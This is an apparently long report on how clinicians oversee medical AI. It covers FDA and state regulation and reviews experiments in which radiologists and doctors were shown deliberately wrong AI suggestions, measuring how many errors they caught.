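A plain-language account of the training data helps a reader who knows what to look for. A doctor who reads that the developer tested a score only on patients under 75 might distrust it for a patient of 88. But many doctors lack the training to judge whether a validation study was large enough, or whether its measure of accuracy suits the ward.

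Even an expert with enough time to review the software's recommendations would miss some failures. The test covers only the basis of the recommendations the software presents, so it does not protect against omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' study of language models. Reading the basis would also not reveal a slow decline in performance. The cardiovascular score became miscalibrated as more people took statins, although its inputs and published method had not changed.

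Software that passes the test is also exempt from the duties that apply to devices, including the developer's duty to report malfunctions to the FDA. The Cures Act does, however, call for a government report every two years on the benefits and risks of the software it excludes. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026) answers the agency's call for contributions to that report. Such a report is a much weaker check than continuous monitoring, but it could bring together evidence that no single practice has.

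### State laws that call for a clinician's review

Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes under certain conditions. These uses include recommendations on diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record. Practitioners must act within the scope of their licence and review all records created with AI in a manner consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use the technology.

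The word "all" makes this broader than anything in the AI Act or the Cures Act. But the condition belongs to a provision about diagnostic use, so it is less clear whether it covers a doctor who uses AI only to write up consultations. The bill also doesn't define a review. A doctor could read an entire drafted note and find it coherent, or compare it with what the patient said, but only the comparison would reliably reveal that the program had left out a penicillin allergy.

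California instead gives clinics and hospitals an incentive to have clinicians review AI-written messages. Under Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, those that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must include a notice that AI produced the message and explain how to reach a person. They may leave out the notice if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The exception makes sense if the provider corrects the draft's mistakes, but if the provider only skims it, the patient gains little and loses a notice that might have prompted them to question a strange instruction.

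### The FDA's two axes of risk

Language models fit these categories badly because one conversation can move from general information to a specific instruction. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on the subject, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy.

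It would apply to few products so far. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, while Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) counts one, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two accounts are easier to reconcile because Innolitics describes UpDoc as using a language model to hold the conversation, with a fixed protocol underneath.

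*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging each function on two axes. The first is what the function does, which has four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

The paper's examples, as Innolitics reports them, show how the axes interact. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash carries little risk, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department carries a lot, even though both only provide information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection carries less risk than starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke.

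On the first axis, a clinician's supervision lowers the risk. Lenz draws a comparison with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, to explain that as autonomy increases, oversight decreases and a wrong output becomes more likely to cause harm. How much supervision lowers the risk depends on the share of wrong actions that clinicians catch. If they catch 60%, the other 40% go ahead, but if they catch only 20%, 80% go ahead. A grid that records only whether a supervisor is present would put both cases in the same place.

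In the paper, the FDA does ask about users who may be unable to judge an output. According to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), these include people who use functions that take measurements, process signals or run laboratory tests. The FDA also asks whether tools for patients, or for generalists instead of specialists, carry more risk. A family doctor who consults a chatbot because they are unsure about a rash may miss a wrong suggestion that a dermatologist might recognise at once. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA relates this concern to the independent-review condition in the Cures Act.

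A disclaimer would not solve the problem either. The FDA suggests that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction less directive. That seems right, since the doctor expected to check the instruction may never hear of the conversation.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not settle which generative functions count as devices, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. The law firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published an action plan two years after its 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, and key guidance followed years later.

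### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for stronger monitoring once it is in use. The argument for doing so is that nobody can test every question a doctor might ask a language model, and the model may change after approval. The company that supplies the underlying model may even update it without a request from the device's developer.

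Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares applications for developers, strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before sale measures one version in one population, while monitoring can reveal failures that no such study could predict. It also says companies would save money, which is a reason to read its argument with some care. The first patients would bear more of the uncertainty, and the exchange protects them only if the promised monitoring takes place and somebody acts on the results. Lenz is sceptical because the FDA has previously offered to accept later evidence in place of earlier evidence but, in her experience, has been reluctant to do so, and because some of the new controls might need new legal powers.

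The paper lists three ways developers could monitor a device: repeating the tests it passed before approval, watching for drift, or having independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs. These reviewers judge outputs away from the pressure of a clinic and without having already acted on them. This is a better use of clinicians' skill than expecting each treating doctor to notice a trend.

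The size of the sample matters, though. Suppose independent clinicians examine 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no severe error. If 1% of all outputs contained one, this would still happen about one time in 20, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. A tool that produces 100,000 outputs a month could therefore pass this check and still make nearly 1,000 severe errors a month. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervising. That would allow much larger samples, but Hall Render notes that the FDA recognizes someone would then have to evaluate the supervising systems too.

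### Who should do the monitoring

The FDA asked how to divide this work among developers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others. It received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to *GenAI*, a report from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, and the advice varied widely.

Groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association has called for oversight that is proportionate to risk, protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

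The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, responds to the FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports using the two axes to manage risk and decide how much evidence to ask for, but opposes making them a new classification system. It fears that small differences in how developers describe their products could lead to large differences in regulation, and that companies would then design around the boundaries. It therefore wants objective criteria and worked examples from many fields of medicine.

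The Chamber asks the FDA to consider the whole path from an AI's output to clinical action, including "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer" and the urgency of the case. This would be better than only noting that a reviewer exists. But a qualified reviewer can still be rushed, and the FDA could learn more from a trial in which developers plant known errors and count how many the intended users catch.

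The sides had already disagreed in 2025, when the FDA asked how to measure AI devices in real use. Device industry groups urged the agency to rely on its existing controls (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). One of them, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, suggested that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, may carry lower risk and not require monitoring after sale, according to MedTech Dive. Kopanitsa's study counts against that suggestion, since all four systems proved unstable although nobody had retrained them. The patients, scanners and record systems a locked model works with still change.

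In response to the same request, hospitals and medical groups said that monitoring was necessary but should be the manufacturers' job. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations, counted more than 1,240 authorised AI devices, most of them from the previous three years. The argument is persuasive, because a small hospital could hardly validate even a few dozen products by itself. It also serves hospitals' interests, since whoever has the duty to monitor may find it harder to avoid blame for a failure.

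Developers cannot monitor their products alone either, because the hospital usually holds the diagnoses that show whether an output was right. A workable rule would have to require hospitals to share those diagnoses in a common format, with patients' privacy protected. It would also have to require developers to analyse them and tell every customer what they find. Treating clinicians would still need to report problems they notice, such as a program that performs poorly on children's scans.

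## Radiologists given wrong AI readings

European and American rules do not require anyone to count how many AI errors clinicians catch. Researchers can count them by showing clinicians wrong outputs and comparing their answers with the correct ones. Radiology suits clinician review because the radiologist can compare the software's reading with the image.

### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with help from a supposed AI system. The system was simulated, which let the researchers choose its mistakes. For each mammogram, it suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, and the radiologist then chose one. Higher categories generally mean greater suspicion of cancer, and doctors use the category to decide on next steps such as a biopsy.

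The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
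| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. Inexperienced radiologists corrected an average of two or three of the 12 errors each. Very experienced radiologists, who had practised for an average of more than 15 years, corrected five or six.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how often the AI's suggestion decided the radiologist's answer. Suppose a radiologist adopts the suggestion in a share *f* of cases and otherwise relies on their own judgement, which is right in a share *a* of cases. The radiologist is then right in *f* + (1 − *f*)*a* of the cases with a correct suggestion and (1 − *f*)*a* of the cases with a wrong one. The difference between these two rates is *f*, which is 60% for the inexperienced group and 37% for the very experienced group. The same equations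 give values for *a* of 49% and 72%, respectively. Under this model, the very experienced radiologists did better both because they adopted the suggestion less often and because they were right more often when they relied on their own judgement.

The calculation assumes that the cases with right and wrong suggestions were equally hard, which the experiment could not establish. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared the results with reading without AI, so the 79.7% does not measure how inexperienced radiologists would have scored on the 12 cases by themselves. But difficulty alone could explain the result only if inexperienced radiologists would have got four out of five of those cases wrong without any misleading advice, which seems unlikely.

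The experiment is strong evidence that a wrong suggestion can sway radiologists at every level of experience, but it doesn't give a catch rate that a hospital could use in planning. Thirty per cent of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Such frequent errors may have put the radiologists on their guard, so radiologists who see one error a week might catch a smaller share. Radiologists in a clinic might also catch more, because they know that a patient depends on the answer and can often look at earlier images or ask a colleague. A real program's errors may also be easier or harder to spot than errors that researchers invent.

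### Cancers that a commercial program missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) avoided two of these problems by using a commercial program and having the same people read the same images with and without it. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read them again with the program, which marked suspicious regions and scored them out of 100. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the program missed and 14 normal mammograms that it wrongly flagged.

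On the 14 cancers the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the program, or from about ten cancers to five or six. The readers could find most of the 14 unaided, so difficulty cannot explain why they missed so many with the program.

On the 14 mammograms with false alarms, specificity, the share of people without the disease whom readers correctly clear, rose from 21% when they read alone to 39% with the software, so they recalled fewer healthy women for further tests. An image in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests a reason. Six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious area on a normal mammogram when reading alone. The program marked three regions but gave them scores of only 35, 35 and 10, and this time only two readers wanted to recall the woman. The low scores may have reassured the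 readers.

This also complicates the main result. If the readers became less willing to recall anyone in the second round, perhaps because they had got used to the test, some of the fall in sensitivity came from that rather than the missing marks. The two effects can't be separated because the unaided round always came first. The test set was also very different from a screening clinic, since 40 of its 60 women had cancer, compared with only a handful in every thousand at a clinic.

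Eye-tracking cameras recorded 0.44 fixations per second on the cancers that the program missed, compared with 0.47 when readers worked unaided. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, describes this as the software "closing our eyes". The phrase is too strong for a difference of about 6%, which can hardly explain why readers detected half as many cancers. They may have looked at the right place and dismissed what they saw.

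An earlier eye-tracking study shows that narrower attention can also help. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. The benefit depends on the cancer being in a flagged area.

### Whether explanations help

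If a program shows why it reached its answer, a clinician might notice when the reason is bad. The American exemption for some decision software relies on this idea. The exemption does not cover programs that read images, but experiments with images can test whether clinicians recognise a bad reason.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran the largest such test in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease.

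Each clinician saw two cases without AI, then six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

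| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). They may have helped a little, but they very probably did not recover all 11 points.

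This failure is striking because the researchers had made the clues easy. In the example, the heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which indicate a patient's age but have nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice that something was wrong with the model. To notice this, a clinician has to know that the coloured area drove the prediction and conclude that a model relying on that area cannot be trusted for this patient. Someone who thinks the heatmap shows where the disease is will instead look for pneumonia near the colour. The clinicians were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and answered a web survey. Radiologists might have interpreted the heatmaps better.

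In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists rate both breasts on 15 mammograms with a simulated AI, which was wrong in eight of its 30 suggestions. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong. Error rates did not differ significantly among those who saw no explanation, a heatmap, or a heatmap and a chart of features such as density and shape. A short video warning about the pitfalls of AI made no significant difference either. These results agree with the earlier study's, but Dratsch worked on both, so they are not fully independent. Another limitation is that more than half the participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week.

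A later experiment in Milan found a large benefit from heatmaps. Filippo Pesapane, who wrote the commentary on training, led a team that had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times: unaided, with AI, and with AI and heatmaps. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the readers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when readers saw the advice first, they followed the altered recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them.

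Two features of the design may exaggerate the effect. First, the heatmap round came last, so the radiologists were reading the same images for the third time, although at least a month separated the rounds. Second, if the researchers altered only the category, the heatmap still reflected the model's original calculation and could contradict the false recommendation. When a real program makes an error, its heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and may support the error. Pesapane himself warns in the commentary that a heatmap shows "where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

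The Milan team also tried showing the AI's advice only after the radiologist had made a decision. Without heatmaps, radiologists changed a correct first answer to match the altered recommendation in 33.9% of readings, nearly as often as they followed it when it came first. Having radiologists decide before they see the AI's output is a popular proposal, but this result suggests that it gives limited protection if they can still change their answers. It would at least give the hospital a record of the first answer.

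### Explanations in words

A language model can produce a written explanation, which a doctor might find easier to check than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

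Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. The researchers conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

The study's figures on wrong advice do not support that conclusion well. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning. With a bare diagnosis, the rate was 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was right. So the reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting errors. It helped more by leading them to accept correct answers. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases rather than 75%. When the researchers looked only at cases in which all three formats were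 right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage over the other formats. A separate analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right still favoured the reasoning.

Radiologists handled wrong advice worst when the AI listed five possible diagnoses. When the first diagnosis was wrong, they adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases. This is surprising because doctors might be expected to question an answer more when they see alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. Alternatively, the list format may have failed on harder cases, where radiologists might have chosen the same wrong answers without help. Its first answer was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, compared with four for the step-by-step format.

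All these cases came from published medical puzzles, and the radiologists knew that no patient was waiting. Other experiments have tested how doctors outside radiology respond to wrong advice from chat systems.

### How far experience protects

The experiments that grouped readers by experience give mixed support to an assumption hospitals often make, that a senior doctor will catch what a junior one misses.

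| Experiment | Measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong suggestions corrected | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| Milan | Wrong recommendations followed, without heatmaps | 41.7% | 30.0% |
| Brain aneurysms | Scans rated normal, without AI and then with a false alarm | 63.3%, then 23.3% | 63.3%, then 63.3% |

The last row comes from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. The AI's false alarms strongly influenced the inexperienced readers but did not change the share of scans that very experienced readers rated normal. Moderately experienced readers were in between, with that share dropping from 60.0% to 46.7%.

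The first experiment had only five very experienced radiologists, and the second had two. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, who had many more participants, found no significant difference by experience. The kind of error also matters, because an experienced reader can inspect a marked spot and recognise a normal variant, but has no mark to inspect when the software misses a cancer. Taib and colleagues' readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and their sensitivity still fell by 32 points on cancers the software missed.

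Skilled readers may lose more by relying on software than weaker readers do. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an analysis of computer-aided detection, an older technology that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. It raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from normal tissue and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. A skilled reader who relies on the software may miss cancers that they would have found without it. A hospital that assigns its best radiologists to supervise the software therefore cannot assume that they will perform as well as they do alone.

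### Readers who doubt the software

Radiologists do not always defer to AI. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial at a Stockholm hospital, software acted as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists for about 55,000 women. According to DOTmed, staff recalled 4.6% of the women flagged by the software alone, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist alone and 57.2% of those flagged by both radiologists. Staff dismissed most of the software-only flags even though missing a cancer that the software had caught could later look bad to a jury. They were not necessarily wrong to do so, since most of those flags may have been false.

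The difference in workflow probably explains much of the contrast with the experiments. In Stockholm, two people judged the mammogram independently before the software's opinion was considered, whereas in most of the experiments one person saw the software's suggestion while deciding.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested whether radiologists trust AI more than they trust colleagues. Four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already read. They were more sceptical of the AI, and the odds that they would overturn a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still somewhat lower when the AI read first, partly because the AI had made more errors than the human first readers.

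Roy and colleagues also describe an older experiment in which clinicians received advice written by humans, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about the same amount whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. Much of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty setting aside a confident opinion. If so, warning clinicians specifically about computers will not help much, which fits the failure of the warning video.

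Greater scepticism can also lead radiologists to reject correct suggestions. In Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' study, when radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time. Their overall accuracy was 64%, while the AI's suggestions were right 73% of the time, even with eight planted errors. If the radiologists had rejected more suggestions at random, they would have caught more of the AI's errors but made more mistakes overall. They needed to know which suggestions to reject, and neither the warnings nor the explanations showed them.

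### Good results for the pair

AI can make clinicians more accurate overall even if they catch few of its errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. It reports that correct AI support raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, and that wrong recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the level without AI. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% cannot increase tenfold. If so, someone who was right half the time without AI would be right 91% of the time with correct support.

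Whether the gains outweigh the losses then depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the standard model added 2.9 points and the biased model subtracted 11.3. The two effects would roughly cancel out if a model behaved like the biased one for a fifth of patients and like the standard one for the rest.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most favourable evidence. Eight pathologists examined 658 lung cases with and without AI, in two periods four weeks apart. Across 5,264 matched pairs of readings, they were 91.7% accurate with AI and 83.2% accurate without it, and they worked faster with AI.

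These figures do not show how many of the AI's errors the pathologists failed to catch. Even a low rate of harm would not show this, because most readings may contain no AI error to adopt. Suppose pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in 0.2% of their readings. Those adoptions would be 4% of the AI's errors if it was wrong in 5% of readings, but 20% if it was wrong in 1%. In the actual trial, agreement among the pathologists rose from moderate to substantial. This is welcome when the AI is right, but it also makes a second opinion from a colleague who uses the same software less independent.

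The largest trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Swedish breast screening to AI-supported reading or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and sorted mammograms by risk so that a single radiologist could read most of them. *The Lancet* published the final results in January 2026.

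Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, brings together the trial's three analyses. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which include those screening missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

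This is much better evidence about what happens to patients than any of the experiments, because it comes from real screening, using a real program with its actual error rate. For a health service deciding whether to adopt that program, the combined performance of software and radiologists is the right thing to measure. But combined performance doesn't show how many of the program's errors the radiologists caught, because very different catch rates can produce the same overall result.

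Suppose the software flags 800 of every 1,000 cancers and misses 200. The totals in the table below match the trial's sensitivities, but the rows above them are invented.

| Cancers found | Without AI | With AI, if readers rely on it heavily | With AI, if readers stay vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 800 that the software flags | 618 | 760 | 685 |
| Of the 200 that it misses | 120 | 45 | 120 |
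| Total | 738 | 805 | 805 |

In the middle column, readers find 75 fewer of the cancers that the software misses than they would have found without it. They gain more than this on the cancers it flags, so the overall result looks as good as in the last column. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to report separately how many of the cancers missed by the software readers found, and compare this with unaided reading of the same images, as Taib and colleagues did.

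The difference would matter if the software became less accurate. Suppose that after an update it flags only 600 of the 1,000 cancers, and readers keep finding the same proportions of flagged and unflagged cancers. The vigilant readers would find about 754, slightly more than the 738 found without AI. Readers who rely heavily on the software would find only 660, so their patients would be better off without it.

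## Doctors given wrong diagnoses by a language model

A doctor who asks a language model for a diagnosis also gets an argument for it, usually in fluent, confident prose. Sánchez thinks such prose plausibly makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. Training is a common remedy for automation bias. The EU's AI Act, for example, will require hospitals to have trained people oversee high-risk systems. Researchers in Pakistan tested how doctors with that kind of training handled wrong diagnoses.

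### Planted errors in three cases out of six

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), and colleagues ran the trial between June and August 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions (vignettes). They could use conventional resources and could also choose to read a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models.

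Half the doctors, the control group, got error-free recommendations for all six cases. The other half got error-free recommendations for three cases and recommendations with deliberate errors for the other three, in random order. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify.

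Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor belonged to. A doctor earned one point for each plausible diagnosis, up to three, and one for each correct finding for or against it. Doctors could also earn up to one point each for as many as three sensible next steps. For the choice of the most likely diagnosis, the best answer earned 18 points and a reasonable one earned nine.

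The control group scored 84.9% on average and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the most likely diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

These averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained an error. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case that had one. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The errors cannot have misled the rest, so scores on those cases may have fallen by closer to 40 points among doctors who read them.

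### Misled, or left without help

The 14-point difference is hard to interpret because the trial had no group that worked without AI. A doctor who spotted a planted error still had to find the right diagnosis some other way, while a doctor in the control group had been given it. Some of the difference would therefore exist even if no doctor had believed the planted errors.

An earlier trial by the same team suggests how large that part could be. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors had 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes. Those with access to the model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Losing that benefit in three of six cases would lower the average score by about 14 points, which is the entire difference in the later trial.

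The close match is partly luck, since the two trials may have used different cases and the doctors with good advice scored higher in the later one. But the match means the result could occur whether doctors recognized many of the errors or followed most of them. The paper's conclusion that wrong recommendations lowered scores "by inducing automation bias" needs further support, such as a count of how often doctors gave the planted wrong diagnosis.

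The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. The same is true of the earlier trial, in which both groups had 20 hours of training that included how to recognise AI errors. The 27.5-point difference in that trial measures the benefit of having the model, so it doesn't support LUMS's claim, made when announcing the trial, that training in how to evaluate AI outputs is essential, though the claim may be right. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign doctors at random to take the course or not, then give both groups the same wrong advice.

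### What clinicians learn about AI

Most clinicians have probably had less preparation than these doctors. In the AMA's survey of US physicians, 27% had received no AI training at all. People also start using AI whether or not they have had training. *The Verification Gap* (Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 373 medical students, doctors and faculty members in Pakistan who were involved in research or academic work, and found that 99.7% used AI. An online survey about AI may attract people who already use it, but there must still be few non-users in that group.

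Courses tend to cover what AI can do and where it fails. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students had a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then did a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) proposes that clinicians should be able to interpret sensitivity and calibration, recognise invented facts in a model's output, check whether alerts work equally well for different groups of patients, and compare developers' claims with published evidence.

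It is hard to tell how many clinicians can do these things. According to Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, no validated test of these skills exists, and studies of clinicians and AI have mostly measured willingness to use it. The most common questionnaire on digital health skills dates from 2006 and asks people to rate their own skills, which they overrate.

Much of that list concerns a system as a whole. A doctor who has mastered it could judge whether a developer tested a product on suitable patients, and would know that language models sometimes give wrong diagnoses in convincing prose, but could not tell from this alone which diagnoses are wrong. To do that, the doctor has to notice a symptom that does not fit or think of a disease that fits better, which depends mainly on knowing medicine. In the earlier Pakistani trial, doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi said in the LUMS announcement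 that this was apparently because the AI had overlooked warning signs and details of the patient's situation.

A doctor's confidence is not much help either. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 medical students correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations lowered accuracy, the correct ones did not significantly raise it, and the students' confidence was not a reliable guide to which of their answers were right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a support system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one, and their confidence did not track the system's accuracy.

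General warnings have had mixed results. According to the full title of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning "mitigates human acquisition of AI bias". In that study, 175 university students, with an average age of 18, sorted coloured cells to detect an invented disease. They had no medical knowledge to fall back on and nothing else to attend to. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested a short warning video on radiologists reading mammograms and found that it made no significant difference.

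### A traffic light for each recommendation

Qazi's team later tried telling doctors which recommendations to doubt (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). They gave 72 doctors with AI training six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, both groups received deliberate errors in the recommendations for three vignettes. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. The researchers had calculated each rating by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families.

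The group with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This trial provides better evidence than either of the team's others that trained doctors can be helped to cope with wrong advice. The researchers tested the two cues together, so their separate effects are unknown. But the doctors had already learned in general terms that models make mistakes, and only the traffic light differed from case to case. Some of the gain may also have come from green lights encouraging doctors to accept correct recommendations.

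The traffic light probably looked more reliable than it would be in a clinic, because the researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations. The three rating models were not especially likely to make the same errors. When a model produces an error of its own, other models trained on similar text may make it too. The doctor would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis, which could be worse than seeing no light.

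### An assistant that listens to the consultation

A doctor often forms a diagnosis while talking to the patient, so an assistant that makes suggestions during the conversation could influence the questions the doctor asks. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested such an assistant with 13 family doctors from the Madrid region. Each doctor held 20 spoken consultations with a language model that played the patient. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases.

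In 140 randomly chosen consultations, the assistant listened and showed the doctor a changing list of possible diagnoses, with brief reasons and suggested questions. In the other 120, it generated diagnoses in the background without showing them to the doctor. Doctors could not look anything up in either condition. At the end, they submitted up to three diagnoses.

After adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among those three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The improvement might be smaller in a real clinic, where doctors without AI can consult guidelines or colleagues. One of the three authors works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, though the team has published the full data.

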